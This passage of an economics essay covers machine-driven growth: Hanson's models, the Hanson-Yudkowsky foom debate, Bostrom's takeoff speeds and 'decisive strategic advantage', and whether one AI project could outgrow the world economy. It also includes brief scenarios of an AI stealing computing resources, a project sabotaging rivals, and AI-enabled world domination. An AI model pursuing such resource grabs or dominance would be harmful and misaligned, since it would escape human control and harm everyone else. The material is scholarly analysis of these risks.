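Here *r* is the return that investors receive, *p* is their impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person and *n* is population growth. *A* is the total return on investment, *i* is the share of it that investors keep, and *s* is the share of capital devoted to making more capital. Eliminating *r* and *g* gives *A* = (*p* − *n*)/(*i* − *s*).

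For 1995 Hanson used *p* = 3%, *n* = 1.4%, *i* = 0.5 (admittedly a guess) and *s* = 0.34. The total return is then 1.6%/0.16 = 10%, and consumption per person grows by 0.34 × 10% − 1.4% = 2% a year. If *s* rose to 0.49, the total return would be 1.6%/0.01 = 160%, and growth would be 77% a year. The economy therefore has a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits the return, and a fast mode, in which they save almost as much as they can and technology determines the growth rate. But for growth to reach 77%, even the worst project that anyone funded would have to return 160%.

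Few inventions could do that, because most run into bottlenecks. Hanson gave the example of electricity. Even if generating it cost almost nothing, consumers would still pay for delivery, which he said was most of the price. Competition also wastes some of the benefit. Nobody owns the right to start a particular kind of business, so investors race to be first, and they begin as soon as they expect an ordinary return. He cited Microsoft, whose control of PC operating systems gave it many very profitable opportunities. Rivals had earlier spent heavily competing for that position because they could see its value.

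Hanson concluded that no single technology was likely to cause a sudden jump, though many together might bring the world to the fast mode by about 2150. He got that date by extending a line through four estimates of *s*/*i*, which rose from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995. The earliest estimate relies on data from only two countries.

### A growth model with machine workers

There is one kind of technology that would improve almost every project at once, and that is a machine that can replace workers. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), added such machines to a standard growth model:

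*Y* = *A L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ.

*Y* is output and *A* is now the general level of technology. *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Machines with human-level intelligence count as labour, so *L* is the number of human workers plus machine workers. At first machine workers cost more than people, so nobody builds any. But the price of computers keeps falling, and eventually investors can make money by building machine workers and collecting their wages.

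The growth rate of output in this model is

(technology growth + α × population growth + γ × yearly fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − γ).

Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology growing by 1% a year and population by 1.5%. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, a continuously compounded fall of 34.7% a year. Before machine workers, the numerator is 1% + 0.4% + 0.7%, or about 2.1%. Dividing by 0.48 gives 4.3% growth, so the economy doubles every 16 years.

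Once machines do the work, labour becomes another product of the computer industry, so its 0.25 moves from α to γ. The numerator is now 1% + 0.27 × 34.7%, or 10.4%, and the denominator falls to 0.23. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. Workers now get cheaper as fast as computers do, and investors can multiply labour, which used to grow only as fast as the human population.

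If some jobs always went to people, perhaps because customers liked being served by a human, growth would be slower. With a share of 0.05 for such jobs, the doubling time is 27 months. In another version, where technology improves with experience, the results are extremely sensitive to this share. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible and output accelerates without limit. This sensitivity is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than any particular number. Hanson called his main figures conservative because they assume that technology does not improve faster when the economy grows faster. But he also assumed that machines never wear out and that investors can build new ones instantly.

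### Doubling times since the Stone Age

Hanson also argued from history. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he divided the human past into eras of steady growth.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
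| Next era, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 60- to 250-fold |

Hanson's forecast for the next era is faster than the pattern alone supports, since dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. He also expected the change to be abrupt, because each earlier transition took less time than the old economy took to double. If the next transition resembled the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold over the next two years.

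Two transitions are a very small sample, and the older figures are weak. Hanson had only two population figures for hunters and gatherers, about 10,000 at the start of the era and 4 million at its end, two million years later. His doubling time of 250,000 years assumes that growth was fairly steady in between, which can't be established from two figures. The measure also changes, from population in the first era to output in the last.

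Hanson found up to three more cases by going further back, but they make the problem worse. His 2008 list of eras begins with the expansion of the universe and the growth of animal brains. In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he drops the expanding universe and starts with genomes, which he says doubled every half billion years from about ten billion years ago, although the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old. Someone who can choose what to measure in each era has a good chance of finding a regular series. A reader of Hanson's blog suggested that the only real singularity was the evolution of humans, because it replaced genetic change with the exchange of ideas.

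Hanson replied in IEEE Spectrum that it would be foolish to be confident that the pattern will continue, but also foolish to ignore it, since there is little other evidence about what such a transition would be like. He later complained that the printed article was bolder than his draft. He had written that a change just as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions "may" come, but in the printed version he expected a "more dramatic" one.

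That defence works better for the size of a possible jump than for its date. His 2001 paper cited a projection from past trends that put the median date for doubling times of one to two years at around 2025, and that date has passed without such growth. In 2008 he wrote that the next transition was already overdue if eras last for similar numbers of doublings, or due by about 2075 if the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as the era of brain growth did. The investment model had given a date of 2150.

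### The rising sea of machines

Hanson thought whole brain emulation was the most likely cause of the next jump. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The first such machine might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy a few thousand.

Hanson compared jobs to a landscape to explain why this would matter so much more than earlier automation. The high ground is work that people do much better than machines, such as gourmet cooking. Machines already do everything below sea level, and the water rises as they get cheaper or more capable. Machines take the jobs at the shoreline, but they also make the remaining human work more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of stable hands and raised the pay of car designers. Wages rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger, and so far they have mostly risen.

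An emulated brain would be roughly as good as a person at nearly everything. Once emulations were only slightly too expensive to compete with people, a small fall in their price would therefore let them take over most jobs at once. In the 2001 paper, Hanson estimated that machines could go from doing a quarter of all kinds of job to doing three quarters in four years. He assumed that computer prices halved every two years, output per person grew by 22% a year, and people's advantage over machines was three times larger in a job near the top of the range than in one near the bottom.

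He gave three reasons why growth would speed up after that. Firms could build workers much faster than parents and schools can raise them, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. And a faster-growing economy would buy and develop more computers, so computers would improve even faster.

None of this requires an intelligence explosion, because the machines only have to match people. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson pointed out that factories can already produce their own value in new equipment within weeks or months. The economy cannot grow that fast today because there would be nobody to operate the extra equipment. If factories made the workers too, output would be proportional to capital. If every $100 of machines, including machine workers, produced $40 of new machines a month, the economy would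 double in about two months with everything reinvested, and in a little under four with half reinvested.

Hanson argued that the possibility of AI improving AI is not enough reason to expect it to cause the next jump in growth. Thousands of feedback loops are imaginable, such as denser cities leading to better ideas for taller buildings, but growth has jumped perhaps five times in history. He debated this at length with Yudkowsky, who thought that a single AI project might outgrow everyone else.

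### Wages, interest and owners

As long as machines had not taken over every job, people with the right skills could earn more than ever, for example by serving rich customers who wanted human staff. If machines took over every job, wages would fall below what a person needs to live on. In the 2001 model, wages fall roughly as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years.

Hanson expected the wealth of people who owned land, or businesses that built and maintained machines, to grow about as fast as the economy, and interest rates to be about as high as the growth rate. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 invested across the whole economy would become about $41 million in a year. He thought even a small part of such wealth would let people live comfortably, but someone with no savings and no benefactor would get none of it.

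Owners who lived on their investments would still lose ground to those who reinvested everything. If they spent a tenth of each month's return, their wealth would grow by 90% a month while the economy grew by 100%. After a year they would be about 2,200 times richer, but their share of the economy would have fallen by almost half.

Most workers would be machines, and their numbers would grow even faster than output. Competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Hanson listed that cost as rent on a tiny body and a few cubic centimetres of space, occasional spare parts, power, cooling, and a network connection. Investors would copy the few minds that worked hardest and complained least.

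Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes this economy in far more detail. The emulations, or "ems", descend from a small number of unusually productive people. They live in a few very dense cities, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. They work for firms, pay rent and compete for jobs, while humans live elsewhere, supported by their investments. Hanson expected the whole era to last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it, though a typical em would experience that as a thousand years or more.

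### Which assumptions keep the firms in place

Hanson's machine economy has prices, rents, interest, debts and firms, nearly all of which he assumed. The 2001 model assumes that wages are competitive and that investors move their money to wherever it earns most. The growth equation does not depend on these assumptions. A central planner using shadow prices could satisfy the same conditions and get the same 45% growth without private owners. The model therefore shows how fast a market economy with machine workers could grow, without establishing that it would still be a market.

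The investors also need some way to collect the machines' wages. Hanson allowed them either to own the machine outright or to lend it the cost of its creation. In IEEE Spectrum he considered that the machines might legally be slaves, illegal workers, free minds that their landlords could evict, or free minds that their creditors could repossess. He thought his economic conclusions would be much the same in each case, and they would be, as long as somebody enforced the investors' claims. His argument also requires strong security against bootleg copies, because a trained mind that anyone could copy would sell for little more than the hardware it ran on.

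Hanson expected enforcement to hold because the machines would be part of human society. He noted that tall and short people do not go to war because they trade and intermarry, while most wars are between separate nations or ethnic groups. But the division in his own scenario is much deeper than height, since people live on income from property while machines work for subsistence pay, in cities too expensive for most humans. Russian peasants and landowners also belonged to one economy, yet the peasants seized the land in 1917.

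Hanson's forecast for markets also benefits from his assumption that the new minds will be brain emulations. This gives him an economy of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, with many minds of similar ability and none able to dominate the rest. His forecast is most persuasive under those conditions, but the language models that firms have built are not copies of human brains.

### Industrial capitalism as the Singularity

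Hanson thought the Industrial Revolution deserved the name "singularity". Shalizi went further in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, arguing that the Singularity had happened and was over by the end of 1918. He found all the features people expect of it in the long nineteenth century. Technology grew too fast for anyone to predict, railways and telegraphs overcame distance, and daily life changed beyond recognition. Markets and bureaucracies were the vast, inhuman systems for processing information, and in his account they had a drive to expand and no concern for the people who made them up.

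Stross made a similar case in December 2017 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He described corporations as old, slow AIs with goals of their own, whose staff carry out procedures much as a computer runs a program. He compared them to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because that is its only goal, and said that Elon Musk feared such a machine while running companies that already behaved a little like one. Land had found the same idea in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which killing a dozen executives would not destroy a multinational because others are waiting to replace them.

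The comparison is useful up to a point, since a corporation can outlive everyone in it and do things that none of them would choose. But it can decide only as fast as its people can hold meetings and write memos, and it can't copy its best engineer. It also depends on employees who may refuse an order, talk to a journalist or leave. An AI that replaced those employees would remove these limits, so we can learn little from two centuries of corporations about how a much faster one would behave. The Industrial Revolution was not a Singularity by the usual definition either, because machine intelligence did not cause it.

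If it does count as a precedent, it is a mixed one for capitalism. Trade is older than farming and survived both of Hanson's transitions, but the leading forms of ownership and organisation fared worse. Farming replaced roaming bands with landed estates, and during industrialisation wage labour and joint-stock companies displaced serfdom and the craft guilds. Someone who expects a third transition because there have been two should also expect markets to survive it in some form, but should be much less sure that the firm will.

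## Whether one AI project could outgrow the whole economy, 2008 to 2026

In Hanson's machine economy, many owners and many minds grow together, and none gets far ahead. Suppose one AI project grew much faster than everyone else. At first it would sell services and spend the money on chips, electricity and expertise. As it learned to make these things more cheaply than its suppliers, it would buy less and less, until it produced nearly everything itself. Markets would then handle only a tiny share of what the world produced, and one organisation would plan the rest, without anyone having to abolish markets or seize anything.

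This is the strongest economic argument that an intelligence explosion would displace markets, because it assumes only that one AI project grows much faster than the rest of the economy for long enough. It does not depend on a wise planner or a hostile machine.

### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

The longest argument about whether one AI project could outgrow the whole economy took place on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, but they disagreed about whether a single hand-written AI might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

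Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself. Once its costs are far below everyone else's, it intends to enter most of the world's industries and dominate them. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never planned to take over the world, but he had a head start on the most powerful invention of the century and a way to use it to keep improving it. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs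 thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, if competitors use the same standards, or if firms buy from each other, because suppliers then share in the winner's gains. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry spread among many groups, whereas the first successful form of life left no trace of any rival.

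### How much a project makes for itself

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outgrown the world, but gave a different reason. Engelbart's tools made it easier to type and rearrange ideas, but people still had to come up with the ideas using brains he couldn't improve. He also depended on outsiders for chips, electricity and most new technology. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a project creates 1% of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%.

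A project could therefore outgrow the economy only if it took over most of the work that its growth depended on. Yudkowsky's example was a molecular factory that could build almost anything, including copies of itself, from common materials. Someone who took a modern computer back to 1950 could not conquer the world with it, because making more would require an industry of chip factories. A self-copying factory with a library of designs would be much more dangerous. He also imagined software researchers running at 10,000 times human speed, so that a 50-minute lead would be worth almost a year of work. A project with a small advantage could then gain a larger one before rivals could react.

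Hanson called such visions "dreams of autarky", meaning self-sufficiency. Cells and small tribes make most of what they need, but modern people and companies depend on one another far more. He noted that nobody was rushing to found self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, although both would be easier than colonies in space. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but connected groups do too, and they remain far ahead.

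An AI project that was better at everything could still have reason to trade. Suppose it can make a pallet of bricks with one hour of machine time, and a human brickworks charges $30 a pallet. If the project is short of machines and can earn $100 an hour by designing chips, it should buy the bricks. But if it can build as many machines as it likes, and an extra hour costs only $10 in hardware and power, it should make the bricks itself. Hanson's argument therefore holds as long as the project's capacity is scarce. Even after that, the project would have to get land and minerals from their owners.

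### Whether AIs would share what they learn

Yudkowsky thought that AIs would find it hard to trade knowledge. Two programs with different designs would form different internal concepts of an apple, and at the time AI researchers almost never transferred one program's learned content to another. He thought an AI could improve itself more easily than it could sell the improvement to an AI with a different design, so the gains would stay with the AI that made them.

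Hanson replied that researchers use incompatible designs because they want to publish papers, while commercial software moves towards common standards. He expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating content, which many developers could share, rather than through changes to its basic architecture. He asked Yudkowsky for evidence of a dense series of powerful insights about architecture. Even twenty of them, each doubling effectiveness, would make a system only about a million times better, which he thought was nowhere near enough.

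Large language models have since provided evidence for both sides. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, yet companies built very capable models in roughly that way. But the data consisted largely of things people had written, so the models inherited a great deal of human content, as he said an AI would have to. The companies also used similar, mostly published designs, and several built leading models at around the same time. By 2026 an AI was a very large industrial product, unlike the program in a basement that Yudkowsky sometimes had in mind.

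### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the disagreement as a question about returns. He illustrated it with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether a chain reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows without further help if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not emerged late, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

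For an AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, one unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two units. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round yields about 117 units. Fifty rounds would take 50 years if each lasted a year, and less than one year if each lasted a week.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

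- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1, because each further gain requires exponentially more work. If improvement grew with the logarithm of effort, 1,000 units of work would buy 3 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would raise the 3 to only about 3.001.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy today. AIs speed up growth gradually, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
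- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1 and the rounds are short. The AI rewrites its own software and rents or steals more computers, so it does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky's case for the explosion relied partly on human evolution. Our ancestors' minds improved greatly without each step taking evolution exponentially longer than the last, and a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. People have never been able to use the gains from science to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because natural selection works nothing like a research laboratory, and Yudkowsky called his short version of it incredibly oversimplified. Hanson had already pointed out that feedback loops rarely speed up a whole economy. He added that a formula containing only two things that speed each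 other up goes to infinity because it leaves out whatever slows them down.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite some direct evidence about software: estimates that doubling the research effort more than doubled efficiency in several kinds of software. From this, they think there is a roughly even chance that AI systems doing AI research would set off accelerating progress without additional hardware. This loop might still not put one project ahead, because *k* might be above 1 for every developer at once.

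### Takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas the vocabulary that most later writers have used. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined the speed of improvement as "optimization power" (the amount of skilled effort going into a system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). Once an AI supplies most of the effort itself, each gain increases the optimization power.

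He called the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He then compared these durations with the usual gap between rival projects. If the leader is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish before anyone else starts. If the takeoff lasts twenty years, several projects will go through it at the same time. In a moderate takeoff, either could happen.

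A project that finished alone might gain what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He thought it might use that lead to form a singleton, but it might also choose not to. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to set up a world government.

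Economic size alone might not be enough either. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the US economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the US cannot dominate it. A country that can answer an attack with nuclear weapons does not need a large economy to resist coercion. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, replied that a country so far ahead economically would probably also develop technology that could disable such weapons. Even so, a project could produce 99% of the world's output well before it could give orders to everyone else.

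### How long it would take to outgrow everyone else

Suppose a project holds 1% of the world's productive capacity and doubles it every month. Everyone else has 99 times as much, so the project would need about 6.6 doublings to catch up if they stood still. If they grow too, the time until the two sides are equal is

*t* = log₂((1 − *s*)/*s*) ÷ (1/*d* − 1/*D*),

where *s* is the project's share at the start, *d* is its doubling time and *D* is everyone else's.

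| Everyone else doubles every | The project equals them after |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 6.7 months |
| 2 months | 13 months |
| 1.5 months | 20 months |
| 1.1 months | about 6 years |
| 1 month | never |

In the top row, the project goes from half of the total to 99% in another 6.7 months. Its starting share makes little difference, since beginning with 0.1% instead of 1% adds only 3.3 months. Whether the rest of the economy also speeds up matters most. The project can reach 99% without making other people poorer, because their output keeps growing throughout.

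The faster projects grow, the more a fixed lead in time matters. Suppose two projects follow exactly the same path, one six months behind the other. If capacity doubles every year, the leader has about 1.4 times as much as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much. A lag that hardly matters in an ordinary industry could therefore leave the follower with far less capacity during an intelligence explosion, even if the lag stayed at six months.

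The ratio would keep widening if growth itself sped up as an economy got larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the essay that Winter-Levy was answering, uses the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

for output at time *t*, starting from *Y*₀. (This *k* is a growth constant and has nothing to do with neutrons.) Take two economies that do not trade, with outputs of 60 and 40, and let *k* be 1/600 with time in years. After nine years their outputs are 600 and 100. Less than a year later, at 9.9 years, they are about 6,000 and 118, so the larger economy has gone from 60% of the total to 98%. Both follow the same law, and the only difference is where they started.

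Davidson put the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the existing total. He thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double only about once a year just after AI matched people at most work.

In the later discussion, Davidson became somewhat more open to the idea that the company could succeed. He decided that the relevant doubling time is the one the company reaches after its AI has improved as far as software alone allows, which might be much shorter. In the version he thought most plausible, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double in a month, with doubling times then getting shorter. At a constant monthly rate, $250 billion grows to only $16 trillion in six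 months. But if the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it passes $400 trillion in about five and a half months. This assumption about acceleration, which nobody can yet test, makes the company's success barely possible rather than hopeless. Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

### What brings the growth rates together

Trade does the most to keep a leading economy from outgrowing the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it refused to trade while everyone else traded with one another, its 25% would compete with their 75%. Forethought therefore concludes that a country or group of countries would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest by refusing to trade. A leader in AI could reach that share. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, roughly as Britain's did in the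 Industrial Revolution, the US share would rise to a little over 70%.

A group that succeeded might later split. If 51 people out of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. But a company is already under one management, and a government can stop part of its country from breaking away.

Suppliers also slow the leader down. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it took years to accumulate the equipment and unwritten knowledge needed to build them. A superintelligent project might work out how to copy the machines, but Davidson thought this would still take months. If the project's lead was shorter than that, ASML could wait and sell to the next project. If the project had prevented anyone else from catching up, perhaps by sabotage,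 ASML would have to accept whatever price the project offered.

The largest uncertainty is how easily competitors could copy the leading project. After OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, other developers reproduced the approach within months, helped by a published graph showing that performance rose with thinking time. When a company sells access to its model, customers can also use the answers to train their own models. Physical products are even harder to protect because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

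Profit gives AI companies a reason to spread their technology. Suppose American firms have the best AI, while most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. The quickest way for these firms to earn money from the AI is to use it to teach German workers how to build robots with German machines, which leaves the robots in Germany. If several AI companies compete for this business, the German factories may keep much of the gain. The more the leading company behaves like an ordinary profit-seeking firm, the less likely it is to outgrow everyone else, because it would have to turn down profitable sales now to gain a larger share later.

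One participant in the online discussion doubted that imitation would be so easy, since people might not understand what a superintelligence had designed, or might understand it only after it was obsolete. This objection is convincing if the imitators are human, but much weaker if they have AI systems only a few months behind.

Easy copying might also make developers more secretive. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, a research group, one speaker said that growth may depend less on the number of researchers than on whether each innovator can cover its costs with a temporary monopoly, through a patent or a trade secret. A company that expected rivals to copy every product within weeks might stop selling its best AI and use it only internally.

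Control over computing power would help a leading AI project even if it couldn't keep its methods secret, because a rival that learned how its model worked would still need chips to run it. A company with a more efficient model can afford to pay more for each chip, and might buy most of the supply. But investors may not give it unlimited money. Yudkowsky mentioned that Warren Buffett's company had beaten the average return for decades, yet investors hadn't moved hundreds of billions of dollars into it, and it had grown mostly by compound interest.

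Hanson warned that if people expect a technology to have a single winner, they will hoard what they know and refuse to trade, producing the contest they feared. He suggested that developers could exchange shares, so that each would benefit if another won. Yudkowsky agreed that beliefs could decide the outcome for technologies of medium difficulty, such as molecular manufacturing. But he expected AI development to involve jumps so large that one participant could leave any sharing agreement and still win.

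Even a very large lead might be temporary. Once the leader had made nearly every possible discovery, its progress would slow and the others could catch up. Forethought argues that the leader could prevent this by claiming unowned resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first collected most of the rest would have an advantage that others could not overcome with any new technology.

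### Fast research, slow factories and slower courts

A month is a plausible doubling time for some parts of an AI project but not for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply was growing about 25-fold a year. They calculate that total effort would have to increase 600-fold over ten years to make progress ten times faster, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Even in their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human total, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

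Progress would be uneven, because mathematics and software need mostly thought and computing, whereas a drug trial takes as long as the patients' bodies take to respond. Clever planning would help, since researchers would have enough thought available to spend the equivalent of millions of years designing one experiment. Judging by current manufacturing rates, the authors think that factories and robots that reproduce without human labour could double their output every few years, or perhaps every few months. They mention that living things can double in days or weeks, which shows that such speed is physically possible but not that engineers will soon achieve it.

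The table compares some current processes with a project that doubles every month.

| Process | Time taken | Monthly doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A typical machine-learning experiment | days | less than one |
| Public notice before a US drug-advisory meeting | at least 15 days | half |
| xAI's first Colossus data centre, inside an existing building | about 4 months | 4 |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | 39 |
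| TSMC's first Arizona chip factory, from construction to volume production | about 3½ years | 42 |
| The US antitrust case over Google's search engine, from filing to the ruling that Google had broken the law | 3 years 10 months | 46 |
| Time in which half of US public companies disappear | about 10 years | 120 |

Slow chip production limits the AI project itself. The project may improve its software every week, but it would need a completely new way of making chips to double its stock of them every month. Until then, it could grow quickly only by using existing chips better or by getting hold of other people's, so it would still depend on its suppliers.

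Slow courts and legislatures make it easier for one project to outgrow the economy, since they might not stop a monopoly before the contest was over. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. Some of the delay comes from rules that a government could change. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator's advisory meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because of the notice the regulator has to give. A president can also act within days in an emergency, and a company would struggle to hide that it was buying up the world's chips.

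Faster economic growth could shorten the lives of firms or leave them about as long as they are now. Daepp and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, found that half of US public companies disappear within about ten years, often through mergers. If they disappear because technology and customers change, their lifespan depends on how much the economy grows. Ten years is about two thirds of a doubling today, so in an economy that doubled every month, half of all firms might be gone in three weeks. If firms last as long as they do because contracts, courts and human careers move slowly, a typical company might still last ten years, or more than a hundred doublings, with the same name and shareholders, while its AI systems replaced everything else about it.

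### Measured progress and the size of the leads

MacAskill and Moorhouse report how quickly AI is learning to do AI research. By early 2025, the best models matched human experts at machine-learning problems with a time limit of up to about four hours, and the length of task that leading models could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, AI would automate many month-long tasks by some time between 2028 and 2031. They warn that such tests present tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real researchers must choose what to work on and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

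Fast progress on such tests doesn't show that *k* is above 1, because human researchers and additional computers also contribute to it. AI might also double the pace of research once without accelerating it further. A company's lead depends on whether it alone speeds up or its rivals do too. Suppose a rival is three months of ordinary progress behind. If only the leader works at double speed, the gap grows to 15 months of ordinary progress after a year. If both do, the gap stays at three months of ordinary progress, which the rival can cover in six weeks.

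AI developers appear to have only short leads over one another. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant suggested, based on recent trends, that the leading American company was about three months ahead. Forethought notes that the Chinese developers of the model DeepSeek-R1 copied American training techniques and improved on them. A company that kept its best model for internal use would be further ahead than it appears from its public products.

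A three-month lead would be too short even for the accelerating version of Davidson's company, which needs about five and a half months. An unreleased model might extend the lead enough, but the company would also need robots that can double their number in a month, and nobody has built any. Chip supply would also limit the company. If AI replaced the best human researchers within a year, most of the chips it ran on for the following two or three years would come from other firms' plants that already exist or are now under construction.

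## Whether abundance would end scarcity, prices and money, 2012 to 2026

If machines doubled their output every month, or even every year, they might soon make more than people could use, whether one AI project or thousands of firms owned them. Some writers think money would then serve no purpose.

### Goertzel and Hibbard on what would stay scarce

In *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected large companies to resist the Singularity because it would make them irrelevant. He suspected that money and exchange matter only while material goods are scarce, and that nanotechnology and later inventions would remove most of that scarcity. He thought people would adapt because their goals are vague, but a public company has the precise goal of making money for its shareholders, so it would prefer a future in which shares still mattered. Goertzel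 suggested that companies might support an "AI Nanny", a global AI system that would hold back radical change, and try to become part of its bureaucracy.

Readers of Goertzel's blog replied that competition would keep companies from holding back new technology. If Intel refused to build the next generation of processors, somebody else would. Goertzel agreed that companies would keep embracing new technology as long as they expected to profit from it. He was asking what they would do once they saw that the next step would make money obsolete and that they could stop it by acting together.

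In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), the economist James Miller worried that companies listed on the stock market would neglect scenarios in which money loses its value. He thought private firms were more likely to consider them, because a controlling shareholder manages most private firms. Since 2012, the largest technology companies have competed to build more capable AI.

Six days after Goertzel's post, Bill Hibbard (2012), in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, listed three things he expected to stay scarce. The first was intelligent matter, which at present means human brains. If people could add to their own intelligence, some would want to do so without limit, and any finite supply would fall short. The second was influence over public policy, such as the rules for what superintelligent machines may want. The third was land on Earth. Even building an enormous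 inhabited band around a star, as in Larry Niven's novel *Ringworld*, would create only a finite amount of land and use a huge amount of energy. Hibbard also listed usable energy, certain chemical elements and paintings by Vermeer.

Intelligent matter, Vermeer paintings and influence over policy are scarce for different reasons. Factories could keep making intelligent matter, so it would stay scarce only if demand grew as fast as supply. Vermeers are scarce because nobody can make more of them. Influence over policy is limited because two people who want opposite laws cannot both get their way, and money can buy it only where the law allows this or is weakly enforced.

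Hibbard and Goertzel could both be right. Goertzel said that economic thinking would become much less important, but he didn't say that nothing would be scarce. Money might survive only for a few things that most people rarely buy.

### Musk on money in 2026

Elon Musk, whose companies make robots, rockets and AI models, has made the best-known recent forecast that money will stop mattering. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk on real economy*, he said in 2022 that money is only a database for exchanging services and shifting those exchanges over time. He regarded labour as the main limit on production and thought that without that limit, scarcity would lose its meaning except where people create it artificially, as with unique works of art.

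In June 2026 Musk wrote on X about making solar panels on the Moon and launching them into deep space to power AI. He said that conventional money would become irrelevant long before then and that mass and energy would replace dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Mass and Energy Will Replace Dollar*. In July he told *The Economist* that money wouldn't matter in 2036, and asked what anyone would need it for if robots and AI provided more than people could consume, according to NDTV Profit's *Money Won't Matter In 2036, Elon Musk Makes Bold Claim; Explains Why*.

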